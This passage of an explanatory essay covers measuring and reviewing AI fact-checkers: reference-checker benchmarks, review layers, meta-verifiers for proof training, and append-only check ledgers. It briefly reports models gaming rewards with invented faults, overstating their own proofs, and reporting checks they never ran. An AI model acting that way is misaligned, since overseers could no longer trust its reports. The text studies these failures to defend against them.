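A developer who knows d and f can also work out how likely a flagged claim is to be false. Before the check, the odds that a claim in the example is false are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies these odds by d/f, which is 12, so they become 12 to 9, and the probability is 57%. A pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), or 0.42, which lowers the probability from 10% to 4.5%. Written as a probability,

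flag precision = (1 − θ)d / [(1 − θ)d + θf].

A flag from this checker is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one claim in 13 is false.

Fake references in scientific papers are probably rarer than that. Kim and colleagues built the HALLMARK benchmark after the company GPTZero found made-up citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The benchmark's main collection contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine and come mostly from papers published between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the others by altering genuine references or having a language model invent them, and collected the rest from published papers. The errors range from an identifier that leads nowhere to a title with one word changed. A checker has to decide whether each cited work exists as described, but not whether it supports the sentence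 that cites it.

The researchers compared 13 independent checkers on 1,119 of these references. Twelve were language models that answered from memory, and the other only looked up the reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give an article. False-alarm rates ranged from 4.3% for the DOI lookup to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows six of the checkers and bibtex-updater, their own program, which compares references with several databases.

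| Checker | d | f | Flag precision if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater (not independent) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |

Slightly more than half of the references in this test are bad, so the checkers look much better in the test than they would in use. About 71% of GPT-5.1's flags in the test were correct, but only 4% would be if 2% of references were bad. At that rate, a paper with 50 references has one bad one on average. Claude Opus 4.7 would usually find it but would also flag seven or eight genuine references, while DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag 34.

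The share of bad references may be even lower than 2%. GPTZero found made-up citations in about 1% of papers, and most references in those papers were presumably genuine. If 0.5% of references were bad, only 2.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be correct.

The checkers rank in the same order of flag precision whatever the share of bad references, because the ratio d/f is the only property of a checker that affects its flag precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first, but it misses more than half of the bad references, so an editor who has time to examine every flag might prefer Claude Opus 4.7. Kim and colleagues recommend favouring a low false-alarm rate when reviewers' time is scarce and a high detection rate when missing a fake would be much worse than raising an extra flag.

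The ranking of the models is more dependable than their exact error rates. In a smaller test, rewording the instructions changed a given model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the ranking. The newest model in the main comparison dates from April 2026, so the results are also weak evidence about later models.

### How looking things up can add false alarms

Letting a checker search for a reference can raise its false-alarm rate. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search databases of scholarly publications up to five times per reference, its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. If 2% of references were bad, its flag precision would still be 4%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call bibtex-updater, its false-alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1%, and at the same 2% its flag precision would fall from 11%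 to 4.5%.

The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. But many genuine papers are missing from at least one database. To isolate the effect of flagging references this way, the researchers searched three databases for each reference's title and applied three fixed rules to the same results.

| Flag the reference if | d | f |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
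| at least two databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| all three databases lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The evidence was the same in all three cases, but the strictest rule for flagging a reference cut false alarms to a fifteenth. It also missed three quarters of the bad references, because many of them give a real title with the wrong authors or conference, so a title search still finds a match. To catch these, a checker also has to compare the other details with the record it finds, as bibtex-updater does.

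A checker that treats an error message as "no record found" will flag genuine references whenever a database is unavailable, just as it would if their records were missing. One database rejected the researchers' access key during the tests, and another began to require a key in early 2026.

Searching doesn't always cause these problems. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 47.0% of genuine references in the main test, but only 4.5% of those in a separate set of 341 references that ChatGPT had written for other researchers. The genuine references in that set were journal articles that the databases covered well, so the model seldom had to interpret an incomplete match.

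Checkers can also avoid false alarms by returning "no verdict". Most of the models flagged many genuine papers published after their training data ended, so the researchers reminded four of them that their knowledge had a cutoff date. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate on recent papers then fell from 75.9% to zero, but it gave no verdict on 94% of the recent references and 53% of the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, withholding a verdict on 49% of recent references and 9% of older ones, and its false-alarm rate on recent papers fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

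### A two-stage checker

A system can pass these undecided cases to a second checker. In Kim and colleagues' two-stage design, bibtex-updater checks every reference and decides the clear cases, then a language model with search tools checks the rest. In the main test, bibtex-updater decided 882 references and forwarded 237. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. These rates include flags on references that neither stage could settle. If 2% of references were bad, about 35% of the system's flags would be correct.

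The researchers treat this as an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. The program's checks partly match the kinds of error in the test, so it may do less well on errors its designers didn't anticipate. On the separate ChatGPT references, which the researchers didn't create, bibtex-updater on its own caught 92.9% of bad references and flagged 7.6% of genuine ones, which would give a flag precision of about 20%. However, it caught only 3 of the 12 references with the wrong authors.

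The language model, Claude, also seems to have contributed little. Of the 237 references forwarded to it, Claude flagged 151, passed 2 and left 84 undecided. The system counted undecided references as flagged, so it flagged 235. Flagging all 237 without a model would have given almost the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Bad references outnumber genuine ones in this test, and nearly all the forwarded references were bad. In a real set of references, far more of those forwarded would be genuine, and the model would have to recognise them.

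### Does acting on flags help?

Many systems ask the model to rewrite whatever the checker flags. This can repair false claims, but it can also spoil true ones. Let r be the share of detected errors that the model repairs and h the share of wrongly flagged true claims that it turns into false ones. If the model leaves the passed claims alone, accuracy after revision is

θ − θfh + (1 − θ)dr.

The middle term is the loss from spoiled claims, and the last term is the gain from repaired ones. In the example, the checker flags 60 false claims and 45 true ones. If r = 0.5 and h = 0.3, the model repairs 30 claims and spoils 13.5 on average, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.7%. If r = 0.3 and h = 0.6, it repairs 18 and spoils 27 on average, so accuracy falls to 89.1%.

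Both can happen with figures for small-boat arrivals. Suppose a checker compares Gemini's false figure of 12,210 with the total for the year so far and flags it as too low. The model might replace it with 14,526, which is also wrong, leaving the detected error uncorrected. If the checker instead flagged the true figure of 11,884 because of a misprint on an official page, the model might replace the correct figure with the misprint.

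Revision helps if (1 − θ)dr is greater than θfh. For the checker in the example, r must be more than three quarters of h. This minimum ratio of r to h changes sharply with the share of false claims.

| False claims before revision | Revision helps if | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, with r = 0.5 and h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | r is more than 4.1 times h | 98% | 97.1% |
| 10% | r is more than 0.75 times h | 90% | 91.7% |
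| 50% | r is more than 0.08 times h | 50% | 64.3% |

A procedure that improved an older model's answers can therefore make a more accurate model's answers worse, even if the checker and the quality of the rewriting stay the same. When only 2% of claims are false, the revisions add more errors than they remove if the model spoils more than about 24% of the correct claims that the checker flags, even if it repairs every error the checker detects. For comparison, the terminal agents repaired about half of their detected errors on average.

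More checking can also turn a gain in accuracy into a loss. If the system checks each claim five times and rewrites any claim flagged at least once, it detects 70 of the 100 false claims instead of 60. Assuming its false alarms are independent, it also flags 204 true claims. With r = 0.5 and h = 0.3, accuracy falls to 87.4%.

Repeating the whole cycle of checking and rewriting also has a limit. If the rates never changed, accuracy would settle where each round repaired as many claims as it spoiled, which is 95.2% with r = 0.5 and h = 0.3. With r = 0.3 and h = 0.6, it would fall to 85.7%. The 95.2% figure is too optimistic, because d would fall after the first round as false beliefs came to make up more of the remaining errors.

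Deleting flagged claims avoids the risk of making true ones false by rewriting them. In the example, 895 claims would remain and 95.5% of them would be true, a higher share than either kind of rewriting gives. But deletion would also remove 45 true claims, some of which the reader may have needed.

The developer can measure the effect of rewriting without knowing d. Only flagged claims change, so reviewers can label the 105 flagged claims before and after the rewrite and count how many went from false to true and how many from true to false. Comparing the two counts shows whether the rewrite did more good than harm.

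## Checking the checks

To avoid deleting or spoiling true claims, a developer can have a person or a model review each flag before the system acts on it. This second-level review either upholds or overturns the earlier check's verdict. It can err by upholding a wrong verdict or overturning a correct one, and the developer needs to know how often it makes each error.

Suppose a reviewer examines the 105 flags from the 1,000-claim example, upholding 90% of the 60 correct flags and overturning 80% of the 45 incorrect ones. That leaves 54 detections and 9 false alarms, so flag precision rises from 57% to 86%. The detection rate falls from 60% to 54% because the reviewer wrongly clears 6 false claims. The 40 false claims that the checker passed also remain, because the reviewer examined only flagged claims.

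Now suppose another reviewer goes through the 895 passes, finds half of the 40 misses and overturns 5% of the 855 correct passes. This removes 20 errors and adds about 43. The second reviewer overturns correct verdicts half as often as the first but does more harm, because most of the passes were already correct. To avoid adding more errors than the review removes, this reviewer could overturn at most 2.3% of the correct passes.

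| What reviewers examine | Misses | False alarms | Checker errors | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 45 | 85 | 57% |
| Flags | 46 | 9 | 55 | 86% |
| Passes | 20 | 88 | 108 | 48% |
| Flags and passes | 26 | 52 | 78 | 59% |
| Flags and passes, then the new flags | 28 | 18 | 46 | 80% |

In the last row, every pass that the second reviewer overturns goes to the first reviewer as a new flag. This gives a better result than reviewing the flags alone, but it assumes that the first reviewer does as well on these flags as on the original ones and that the second reviewer has something the checker lacked. If the same model reread its own passes from memory, it could find at most 10 of the 40 misses, because the other 30 come from its false beliefs.

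A reviewer should judge the verdict separately from the check behind it. A checker might correctly flag Gemini's figure of 12,210 as false, but only after comparing it with the wrong total. A reviewer who overturned the flag because of the bad comparison would accept a false claim. If a check relied on a misprint, a reviewer who reads only the record of the check will find nothing wrong with it, and will need a second source to discover the misprint.

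Measuring a reviewer's two error rates requires reference labels for the verdicts under review, and those labels can be wrong too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), for example, tests models that judge whether answers agree with their source passages. It induces particular errors in the answers and automatically labels whether each answer adopted the false claim. When a judge flags an answer without the induced error, the flag looks like a false alarm. The test has people reread these answers, and some of the flags turn out to be correct because the answer contains a different error. A reviewer who upheld such a flag would be right, but the automatic label would count the decision as a mistake.

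### Invented faults in mathematical proofs

Second-level review can also be part of a model's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write mathematical proofs and check them. Experts first scored a set of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score. As long as the verifier used the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

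This reward did not depend on whether the listed faults existed. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score but cited a mistake that wasn't there would earn the full reward, and nothing in the training penalized invented faults.

To fix this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, a model that reviews the verifier's analysis. Experts graded a set of analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. A verifier that gave the correct score but invented faults now earned nothing if the meta-verifier graded its analysis 0, and a persuasive analysis couldn't make up for a completely wrong score.

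On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that graded these analyses was also used in training. The verifier may have learned to write what that grader accepts, including imaginary faults that the grader doesn't recognise as imaginary, so the real improvement could be smaller. New grades from experts would have been stronger evidence. Kong and colleagues reduce this risk by telling their grader to judge strictly against the experts' notes, including when it decides whether an objection is a false alarm.

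Shao and colleagues used the same method to teach the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work. When they asked it to write and evaluate a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, which rewards the model for admitting an error and rewards it more for fixing it. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns 0, while a worthless proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

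Human experts couldn't keep labelling ever harder proofs, so the researchers automated the labelling too. For each new proof, the verifier produces several independent analyses. If an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verifications check whether the fault is real, and the analysis counts only if a majority confirm the fault. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses with that score pass this test. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. The system discards proofs that are left without a score or sends them to experts.

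The example of 1,000 claims shows why confirming each fault helps. When one flag from any of five checks was enough to reject a claim, the checks left 30 misses, all from false beliefs, and 204 false alarms. Suppose five reviewers, each as accurate as the one who examined the 105 flags, vote on each flagged claim. If they err independently, the false alarms fall to about 12 and the misses stay close to 30. If they all make the same mistakes, about 41 false alarms remain. Independence is doubtful in DeepSeek's system, because the researchers trained a single model both to find faults and to confirm them.

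The majority vote also applies only to analyses that report a fault. If every analysis misses an error, the system labels the proof correct, and the verifier learns from that label. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't report the rate of agreement or how many flawed proofs were labelled correct.

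The best evidence for the whole system comes from experts who graded its final proofs. They judged that it fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including five of the six at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. That is encouraging, but 24 problems are too few to show how often a wrong proof would pass all 64.

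### Medical notes and the standard of review

In mathematics, people can usually agree on whether a fault exists, but reviewers of medical notes also have to decide whether it matters. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 checked each note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

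Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these flags against the note and the transcript. They were instructed to reject a flag if there was any defensible reason to, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. Only 618 flags remained, and the share that remained varied greatly with the type of error.

| Type of error | Flags reviewed | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
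| Invented content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |
| All types, including six not shown | 5,898 | 10.5% |

A reviewer can check a flagged dose by comparing two numbers. In one case, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. An omission is harder to check because the reviewer has to decide whether the missing fact belonged in the note. In a companion study, models that judged notes could usually distinguish notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but did little better than chance when content was missing.

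The reviewers may have upheld few omissions because most of those flags were bad or because they rejected good ones, so the share upheld is not an error rate. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reread 40 of the rejected omissions. It classed 65% as unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note, and 7.5% as wrongly rejected. In another 25%, the reviewers had rejected the flag because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, although a doctor who looked only in the usual section would miss it. GPT-5.5 had been one of the original reviewers, so it was partly checking its own decisions. A physician reviewed ten rejections without seeing these labels, could judge eight, and found that none of the eight had been wrongly rejected.

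Clinicians also judged samples of the flags without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician author agreed with 20 of 21 upheld flags, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. These small samples suggest that the models rarely upheld a bad flag. But the clinicians also reviewed 13 flags that the models had rated highly important and rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. In total, the models rejected 1,697 flags they rated highly important and upheld about 317. If most of the rejected ones were genuine, the models rejected most of the good flags in this group.

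Between them, the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 flags they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flag. Adding some flags known to be false would have tested this. Doctors may also disagree about what counts as an error. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine, and they agreed only modestly with one another.

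The reviewers' instructions had a much larger effect than the choice of model. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the flags again under more lenient instructions, which asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected. It upheld 79.0% of them. Under the strict instructions, it had upheld 9.3% and GPT-5.5 had upheld 17.8%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% under the strict instructions to 97% under the lenient ones.

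A developer can therefore trade one kind of review error for the other by rewording the reviewer's instructions. A reviewer given strict instructions rejects more bad flags but also more good ones, and a reviewer given lenient instructions rejects fewer of both. Measured error rates apply only to the instructions used in the measurement, and the share of flags upheld is hard to interpret without knowing those instructions.

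### Does every review need a review?

A check can be wrong, and so can a review of the check or a review of that review. This might seem to mean that a careful developer can never stop reviewing, or that each further review should make her less confident. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar argument about human reasoning in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739).

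Hume begins with mathematics, where the rules are certain but people make mistakes when they apply them. Anyone who does a calculation should therefore consider how often they have been wrong before. But they may also misjudge their own record, which is a new reason for doubt, and their assessment of that judgement may be wrong as well. Hume held that every such review weakens the original belief, even if the review is favourable, because the review is only probable. Since the series has no end, nothing of the belief should remain. If each review took away 5% of what was left, for example, the belief would lose about half its strength after 14 reviews.

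Hume didn't think anyone really loses their beliefs this way. He wrote that after the first step or two, the reasoning becomes too strained to affect what we feel sure of. A computer program can run a tenth review as easily as the first, so a developer needs a better reason to stop.

Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, reply that a fallible estimate can be too low as well as too high. Let X be the claim and R the statement that I reasoned well about it. Then

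P(X) = P(X | R) P(R) + P(X | not R) P(not R).

Doubt about my reasoning should lower my confidence in a claim only if I have grounds to think that I was overconfident. Suppose I am 90% confident in X but only 80% sure that I reasoned well, and I think X would have a probability of 60% if I had reasoned badly. My confidence should fall to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 84%. If instead I start at 80%, am 70% sure that I reasoned well, and believe that any mistake made me too cautious, so that X would then have a probability of 95%, my confidence should rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 85%.

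An audit of 105 of a checker's flags puts its precision, the share of flags that are right, at 57%, with a 95% range of about 48% to 66%. If the developer thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 47% or 67%, the chance that the next flag is right is still 57%, the average of the two. Her uncertainty about the precision is a reason to collect more labels, but not to lower the figure. She would have a reason to lower it if she learned that the people who labelled the flags tended to agree with the checker too readily.

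Roush and colleagues find two other gaps in Hume's argument. A doubt about an earlier doubt should restore some confidence, since it suggests that the earlier reduction may have been a mistake. And even if every review lowered confidence, the reductions could shrink. If the first review took away 5 points and each later one took away half as much as the one before, the total loss would never exceed 10 points.

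Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, questions whether we have to keep reviewing our judgements. Defenders of Hume say that stopping is arbitrary, because any reason to review the first judgement is also a reason to review the review. Millican answers with the example of someone who solves a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the solution is wrong. Her records show that she gets 95% of such equations right, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to her. If she doubts the 95%, she should recount her past results. Assessing her own self-assessment would help only if she had a record of earlier self-assessments and an independent way to check their accuracy.

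If she has such a record and it shows that her estimates are usually 3 points too high, she should lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance, but she has no reason to change her solution to the equation. One level further up, she will almost certainly have no record, and more reflection would give her no basis for a correction.

Millican also compares a chain of messengers with a group of separate witnesses. Each person who passes on a message adds another chance of error. If each passes it on correctly 90% of the time, the message has only a 66% chance of surviving four of them intact. When separate witnesses report the same event, each report usually makes it more likely that the event took place. A reviewer who sees only the previous reviewer's summary is like another messenger, while one who looks up the Home Office figure for small-boat arrivals is more like a new witness,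 whose favourable result should increase the developer's confidence. Millican traces this objection back to Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher and contemporary of Hume.

These replies show that Hume's regress isn't inevitable, but any particular chain of reviews may still be unreliable. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that review other models' judgements, concludes that adding more layers of review has limited value. The models have similar biases, and their reviews mostly test whether a judgement is consistent, not whether it is true.

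### When to stop

A developer should add a review only if the errors it removes are worth more than the errors it adds and the cost of carrying it out. Let w be the share of verdicts that are wrong, a the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer overturns and b the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer overturns. If correcting a wrong verdict is worth G, spoiling a correct one costs L and each review costs c, the net gain per verdict is

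w × a × G − (1 − w) × b × L − c.

Suppose a false alarm costs £1, a miss costs £4 and a review costs 5p. The table applies the formula to the reviewers in the example. For the third row, suppose also that a developer can pick out 200 suspicious passes that contain 25 of the 40 misses.

| What the reviewer examines | Share wrong (w) | Gain per verdict before the cost of review | Gain after it |
|---|---|---|---|
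| 105 flags | 43% | 11p | 6p |
| 895 passes | 4.5% | 4p | −1p |
| 200 suspicious passes | 12.5% | 21p | 16p |
| The 63 flags that survived the first review | 14% | −23p | −28p |

Reviewing the flags saves more money than it costs, but reviewing all the passes loses a little. Reviewing only the suspicious passes is worth more per verdict than reviewing the flags, because each miss caught this way saves £4.

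A second review of the surviving flags would do harm even if it were free. The first review left 54 right flags and 9 wrong ones. Another reviewer with the same error rates would remove about 7 of the wrong flags and 5 of the right ones, saving £7 in false alarms but adding about £22 in misses. The second review would help less than the first because fewer wrong flags are left to find. If misses and false alarms cost the same, it would remove about two more errors than it added, compared with 30 for the first.

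Which outputs are worth reviewing can depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Ignoring the effort of review, reviewing the flags is worthwhile only if a miss is less than six times as bad as a false alarm, because the reviewer removes 36 false alarms and adds 6 misses. Reviewing all the passes is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad.

The rule also depends on error rates that the developer has to measure. If she uses the 60 correct flags to estimate that the reviewer upholds 90% of correct flags, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 95%. Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer upholds at least about 87% of them, so 60 labels are too few to be sure that it is. She should label more correct flags before she adds another layer of review.

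The labels have to come from outside the chain of checks and reviews. The developer can draw random samples of the upheld flags, the overturned flags and the passes, and have people label them from original sources without seeing the verdicts. For a claim about small boats, they would check the official figures rather than ask a third model whether the second was right.

*Grading the Graders* (2026), a study of how models verify reasoning, shows why testing the verifier alone isn't enough. One verifier judged all 42 of its test cases correctly but still failed in use, because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. In another failure, the verifier was never shown the final answer. The study attributes every failure it catalogued to the information the verdict was based on, rather than to the verifier's judgement. More reviews of the same material would not have revealed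 these failures, but comparing the final answers with an independent source could have.

The outside labels can be wrong too, and a second person can relabel some of them to estimate how often. The developer needs to check the labels further only if the errors are large enough to change her decision about the review. Otherwise, she can wait to draw a new sample until the model, the instructions or the kind of claim changes.

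## Recording checks and correcting wrong ones without deleting them

When an audit or review shows that a check was wrong, the developer has to correct it. In an append-only record, where nobody changes or removes existing entries, the developer does this by adding an amendment, a new dated entry that names the earlier one and explains what was wrong with it. Deleting the check or overwriting its verdict is quick, but it hides how often the checker makes mistakes and leaves no way to undo a mistaken correction.

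The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied a similar rule to companies' electronic records since 1997. The rule, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires software to log the time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the log at least as long as the records. Buta, on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, complains that many companies log who changed what and when, and think that is enough. For a check, the old verdict and its evidence have to stay readable, so a log entry that the verdict changed on 12 August would not be enough.

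### What a check record holds

Someone who didn't see a check being made should be able to judge from its record whether it was sound. Suppose a model writes that more than 10,000 people reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026, and the checker passes the claim. The record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 August 2026, 10:02 |
| Claim | "More than 10,000 people reached the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026" (second draft of the answer) |
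| Question tested | Is the official total for the half-year above 10,000? |
| Evidence | Home Office table, row for January to June: about 20,000; copy saved at 10:01 |
| Method | Web search, then a comparison of the two numbers; model version and instructions attached |
| Verdict | Pass |
| Grounds | 20,000 is more than 10,000 |
| Tool log | Link to the log of the search and the page opened |

The claim is true, because the official total was 11,884. But a reviewer who opens the saved copy will find that the checker read the row for 2025, when about 20,000 people arrived. The check was unsound, although its verdict was correct. The reviewer needs both the exact wording of the claim and the saved copy to see this. A link alone might not be enough, because the page could change before she opens it.

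Recording the question a check tested shows how much a pass covers. If a check only repeated Gemini's subtraction, the recorded question would be "Is the subtraction right?"

A US food-safety rule, eCFR's *§ 117.305 General requirements applying to records*, requires companies to record the actual values they observe, and to do so as they work. Both requirements make sense for a model's checks. If the model records "about 20,000" instead of "above the threshold", a reviewer has a specific figure to question. Recording during the check also helps because a model asked the next day how it checked a claim may give a plausible account that doesn't match what it did.

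The software that runs the model should record the times, the model version and the tool log for each check, because a model can report a check that it never ran. The model supplies the question, the verdict and the grounds for the verdict, but it shouldn't have permission to edit an entry afterwards.

*Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* (2026), a blog post about recording the decisions of AI agents, recommends noting how the system obtained its evidence. In its example, a record that cites version 7 of a security policy looks the same whether the system had just fetched the policy or was relying on a stored copy. If version 8 had already come out, a decision based on the stored copy would be wrong even though the record was complete and consistent. The post also recommends keeping evidence that went against the decision. A checker that finds one page supporting a claim and another contradicting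 it should save both, or a later reviewer will see only the supporting page.

Missing fields are hard to restore later. Kim and colleagues published 42 result files with their benchmark of reference checkers. Three include the time of the run and a hash of the test data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The others predate this practice, and none of the 42 gives the version of the checking tool. A program that tests whether the results are still current therefore reports them as unverifiable, though they may be perfectly good. An audit of the benchmark changed 27 labels, and readers could use a hash to tell whether a file's scores came from before or after that change.

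Most of the model names in the study are also aliases, which a provider can point to a new version. The record should therefore include the date of the run and, where the provider offers one, a dated model version.

A claim with no flag may have passed a check, been checked without a verdict, or never been checked. If the software shows all three as a blank, readers will probably take the blank for approval, so the record should use a separate entry for each.

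| Entry | What happened | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, no fault found | the checker tested a stated question and passed the claim | the claim survived that test |
| Checked, no result | the checker looked but returned no verdict | nothing yet about whether the claim is true |
| Not checked | no check took place | nothing |

An entry of "no result" is worth keeping because it can save someone from repeating the same search. *Colombo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for research in mathematical optimization that stores a failed search as inconclusive, and records that something is impossible only if it has a separate argument for that. A reference checker could similarly write "no match in three databases on 5 August" instead of "this paper does not exist". The entry should also give the reason there is no verdict. If a database was down, the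 software can try again the next day, but if two official sources disagree, a person may have to look.

### Writing an amendment

The amendment to the small-boats check could read: "Entry 1 used the total for 2025. A reviewer found this on 12 August. The pass is withdrawn." The original entry stays unchanged, including the wrong row. The developer then runs a new check on the claim and reopens anything that relied on the old check.

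Scientific journals follow much the same procedure when they retract an article. In its *Retraction Guidelines*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) asks editors to publish a notice that links to the article, identifies it, gives the reason and names whoever is retracting it. The notice should appear promptly, be free to read and be easy to tell apart from other kinds of correction. The current version, *Retraction guidelines* (2025), presents retraction as a way of correcting the literature and includes honest error among the causes. Amendments should be equally matter-of-fact, because people are more likely to report their own mistakes if the entry describes the fault without assigning blame.

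Naming whoever found the fault lets the developer measure how reliable that reviewer is. The reason for the correction matters too, but people tend to leave it out. *Help:Deprecation*, a page on the volunteer-edited free database Wikidata, asks editors to mark wrong statements as "deprecated" instead of removing them, and always to give a reason, such as "incorrect value" or, for a date of death, "person found to be alive". An old comment on the project's bug tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, put the number of deprecated statements at about 50,000, of which only about 400 had a reason attached. A developer whose amendments were missing that many reasons couldn't tell whether her checker's main problem was poor searching or misread tables.

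The amendment should also record whether the verdict was wrong and, separately, whether the check was unsound, because each combination needs a different correction.

| Original verdict | Original check | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | unsound | passed "more than 10,000" using the 2025 total | withdraw the pass and check again |
| wrong | sound | flagged 11,884 because of a misprint on an official page | replace the flag and look for other checks that used the page |
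| wrong | unsound | passed 12,210 after repeating the subtraction | replace the pass and change what the checker tests |

Withdrawing a verdict and replacing it are different steps. After the reviewer withdraws the pass on the small-boats claim, the claim may still be true, but it has no valid check until someone runs a new one. A reviewer who already has the right evidence can do both steps at once, but the new verdict still needs its own record, with its own saved copy.

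### A worked ledger

Suppose the model also wrote that arrivals averaged more than 3,000 a month in the first half of 2026. The checker tested this by dividing the 20,000 from its earlier check by six, which gave about 3,300. A week later, the ledger has six entries.

| Entry | Date | Type | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 August | check of "more than 10,000 arrivals" | Home Office total is about 20,000 | pass |
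| 2 | 5 August | check of "more than 3,000 a month" | 20,000 from entry 1, divided by 6, is about 3,300 | pass |
| 3 | 12 August | amendment to entry 1 | the total was for 2025; found by a reviewer | pass withdrawn |
| 4 | 12 August | amendment to entry 2 | the check used the figure from entry 1 | pass withdrawn |
| 5 | 12 August | new check of "more than 10,000 arrivals" | total for January to June 2026 is 11,884 | pass |
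| 6 | 12 August | new check of "more than 3,000 a month" | 11,884 divided by 6 is about 1,980 | flag |

The claim about 10,000 arrivals still passes, as it did at the beginning, but the pass is now based on evidence about the right year. The model was right to make the claim, and the developer can leave it in the answer.

The false monthly average, which nobody had questioned, was discovered only because a reviewer corrected the check behind a true claim. A developer who amended only wrong verdicts would have left entry 1 alone, since its verdict was correct, and the false average would have stayed in the answer.

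If the developer had deleted entry 1, entry 2 would still cite a figure of 20,000 with no source. A later reader could recalculate the average from that figure, get 3,300 again and find nothing wrong.

### Finding what relied on a check

In a ledger of six entries, a reader can see that the monthly average depended on the first check. With thousands of entries, software has to find such links, which it can do only if each check lists the earlier entries it used.

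In 1979, Doyle wrote a program for this kind of problem, called a truth maintenance system. It stores the reasons for each belief and counts the belief as "in" while at least one of those reasons holds, and "out" when none does. If a reason fails, the program follows the stored links to every belief that depended on it. The program stops using a belief that is "out" until it has a new reason for it, but the belief isn't necessarily false.

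On 12 August, the claim about 10,000 arrivals would go out when the reviewer withdrew entry 1 and come back in with entry 5. If the developer had also checked the claim against a second, independent source, it would have stayed in throughout. Doyle's program excludes circular support, which can easily arise when a model checks itself. The model may write a claim into a summary, find that summary in a later search and cite it as evidence for the claim.

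Deciding what counts as relying on a check takes some care. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a standard vocabulary from the web standards body W3C for recording where data came from, describes each product as the result of an activity for which some person or program is responsible. It distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. If a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, she has used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, a checker may open five pages but base its verdict on only one.

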